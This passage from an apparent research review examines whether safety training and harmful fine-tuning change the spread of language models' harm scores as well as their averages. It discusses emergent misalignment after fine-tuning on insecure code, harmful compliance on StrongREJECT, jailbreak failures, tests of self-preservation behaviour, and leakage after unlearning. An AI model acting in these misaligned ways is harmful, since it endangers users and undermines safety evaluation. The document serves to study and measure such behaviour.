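They conclude that the training mostly removed borderline answers and left the most harmful ones in place, rather than shifting all scores evenly. The table does not establish this, because an even shift could produce the same results. If the judge mostly gives scores in multiples of 10, as the identical results for neighbouring cutoffs suggest, and training raises every score by 10, then the share below 20 would fall by the share of answers that used to score 10, and the share below 30 would fall by the share that used to score 20. The results would match the table exactly if 1.6% of answers had scored 10, 4.3% had scored 20 and 6.7% had scored 30 before training.

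Knowing the share of answers below each cutoff before the intervention would help answer the question. If only 2% of answers had scored below 20, for example, a fall of 1.6 percentage points would have removed most of the worst answers. Africa and Mani have more than 500,000 scored answers, so they could calculate the shift function and the average score of the worst 5% with little sampling noise.

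Their results on StrongREJECT, a general test of compliance with harmful requests, are also ambiguous. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and 489 of 494 runs scored higher. Higher scores mean more harmful compliance according to the main text, but safer behaviour according to a passage in the appendix. If the main text is right, the training made nearly all of these models more harmful on this test, including many whose original misbehaviour had decreased.

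### Uneven emergent misalignment

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the variance of safety scores before and after training. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on narrow datasets, most of them harmful, such as insecure code and bad medical advice. They generated 50 or 100 answers to each test question, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). For each question, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to compare the fine-tuned models with the pre-trained model.

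| Test questions | Fine-tuned models | Significant difference in means | Significant difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 from earlier research on emergent misalignment | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| 320 about harmful topics | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,414 general user questions | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The significance threshold was p < 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce so many significant differences. The lower rates of significant differences with 24 questions are probably due to low statistical power. On the general questions, at least one model's scores differed significantly in standard deviation but not in mean, so a change in the average score may not explain every change in spread.

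These tests pair the questions correctly and compare the spread of repeated answers to each question. But they do not isolate the effect of the harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned models that already had instruction and safety training, while their comparison model had neither, so the differences combine the effects of all three kinds of training. The paper does not report whether the standard deviations rose or fell, or by how much. The Wilcoxon test can also miss a change if the spread rises on some questions and falls on others.

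The data show more clearly that the effects were unequal, with the amount of misalignment varying greatly from question to question. The average correlation between a question's mean score in the pre-trained model and in a fine-tuned model was only about 0.3. If both sets of means had the same standard deviation, the changes in those means would have a standard deviation about 1.2 times as large. With at least 50 answers per question, sampling noise is unlikely to account for most of the variation in these changes.

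Some of this unevenness seems to exist before fine-tuning starts. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variance in the later scores from the model's internal activations on each question before fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues similarly found that, after safety training, two models' failures on individual jailbreak prompts were more alike if the models came from the same pretraining run, even when their safety datasets differed.

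Testing with too few questions can also produce uneven results. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of learning schedules in which one model had learned the harmful data better but behaved less harmfully elsewhere. The largest gap in harmlessness between such models fell from 18.8 points with 24 general questions to 4.1 points with 200. They concluded that the schedules made little real difference.

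### Self-modelling and unlearning

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict their own behaviour, for example whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. Training on a mixture of such tasks improved the average score for all three models they tested. Training only on conversations designed to test alignment-related behaviours, such as self-preservation, improved two models but made Qwen3-8B worse.

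The researchers report averages over five or 20 seeds, but in this study a seed determines which test examples and prompt templates the evaluation uses. The intervals around these averages therefore describe uncertainty from the choice of test material, and cannot show whether repeated training would give more or less variable results. If the evaluator uses the same seeds before and after training, pairing the results by seed would remove much of this uncertainty from the estimated gain, but the estimate would still concern a single trained model. The scores also measure how accurately a model predicts its own behavior, so a change in their variance would not be a change in the spread of harm.

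Spread matters more directly for unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from a trained model, because one answer that reveals a secret may be enough to cause harm. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten et al., 2024) scores a model by both the mean and the standard deviation of the information it leaks. Suppose one model reveals 20% of a private document in every answer, while another reveals the whole document in one answer out of five and nothing in the rest. Both leak 20% on average, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 40 percentage points for the second.

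This measure penalises occasional large leaks that an average would hide. But if an evaluator adds the two parts into one score, a fall in the total could come from either part, so it is better to report them separately as well. As with harm scores, the standard deviation can also fall just because the mean has moved closer to the floor.

### The missing variance test

No published study appears to have used a standard variance test, such as the Brown–Forsythe or Pitman–Morgan test, to compare safety scores before and after safety training. Nguyen and colleagues ran Levene's test during mathematics training, but they compared questions rather than stages of training. Zhang and colleagues tested standard deviations after harmful fine-tuning rather than after safety training.

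Developers already have enough data for such a test. With 9,000 prompts per model, as in OpenAI's study, the sample-size formula given earlier implies an 80% chance of detecting a 6% difference in standard deviations, even if the scores have a kurtosis of 9 and the evaluator ignores the pairing. A test on the prompt averages would also need to account for the change in the mean and for sampling noise, since OpenAI collected only four answers per prompt.
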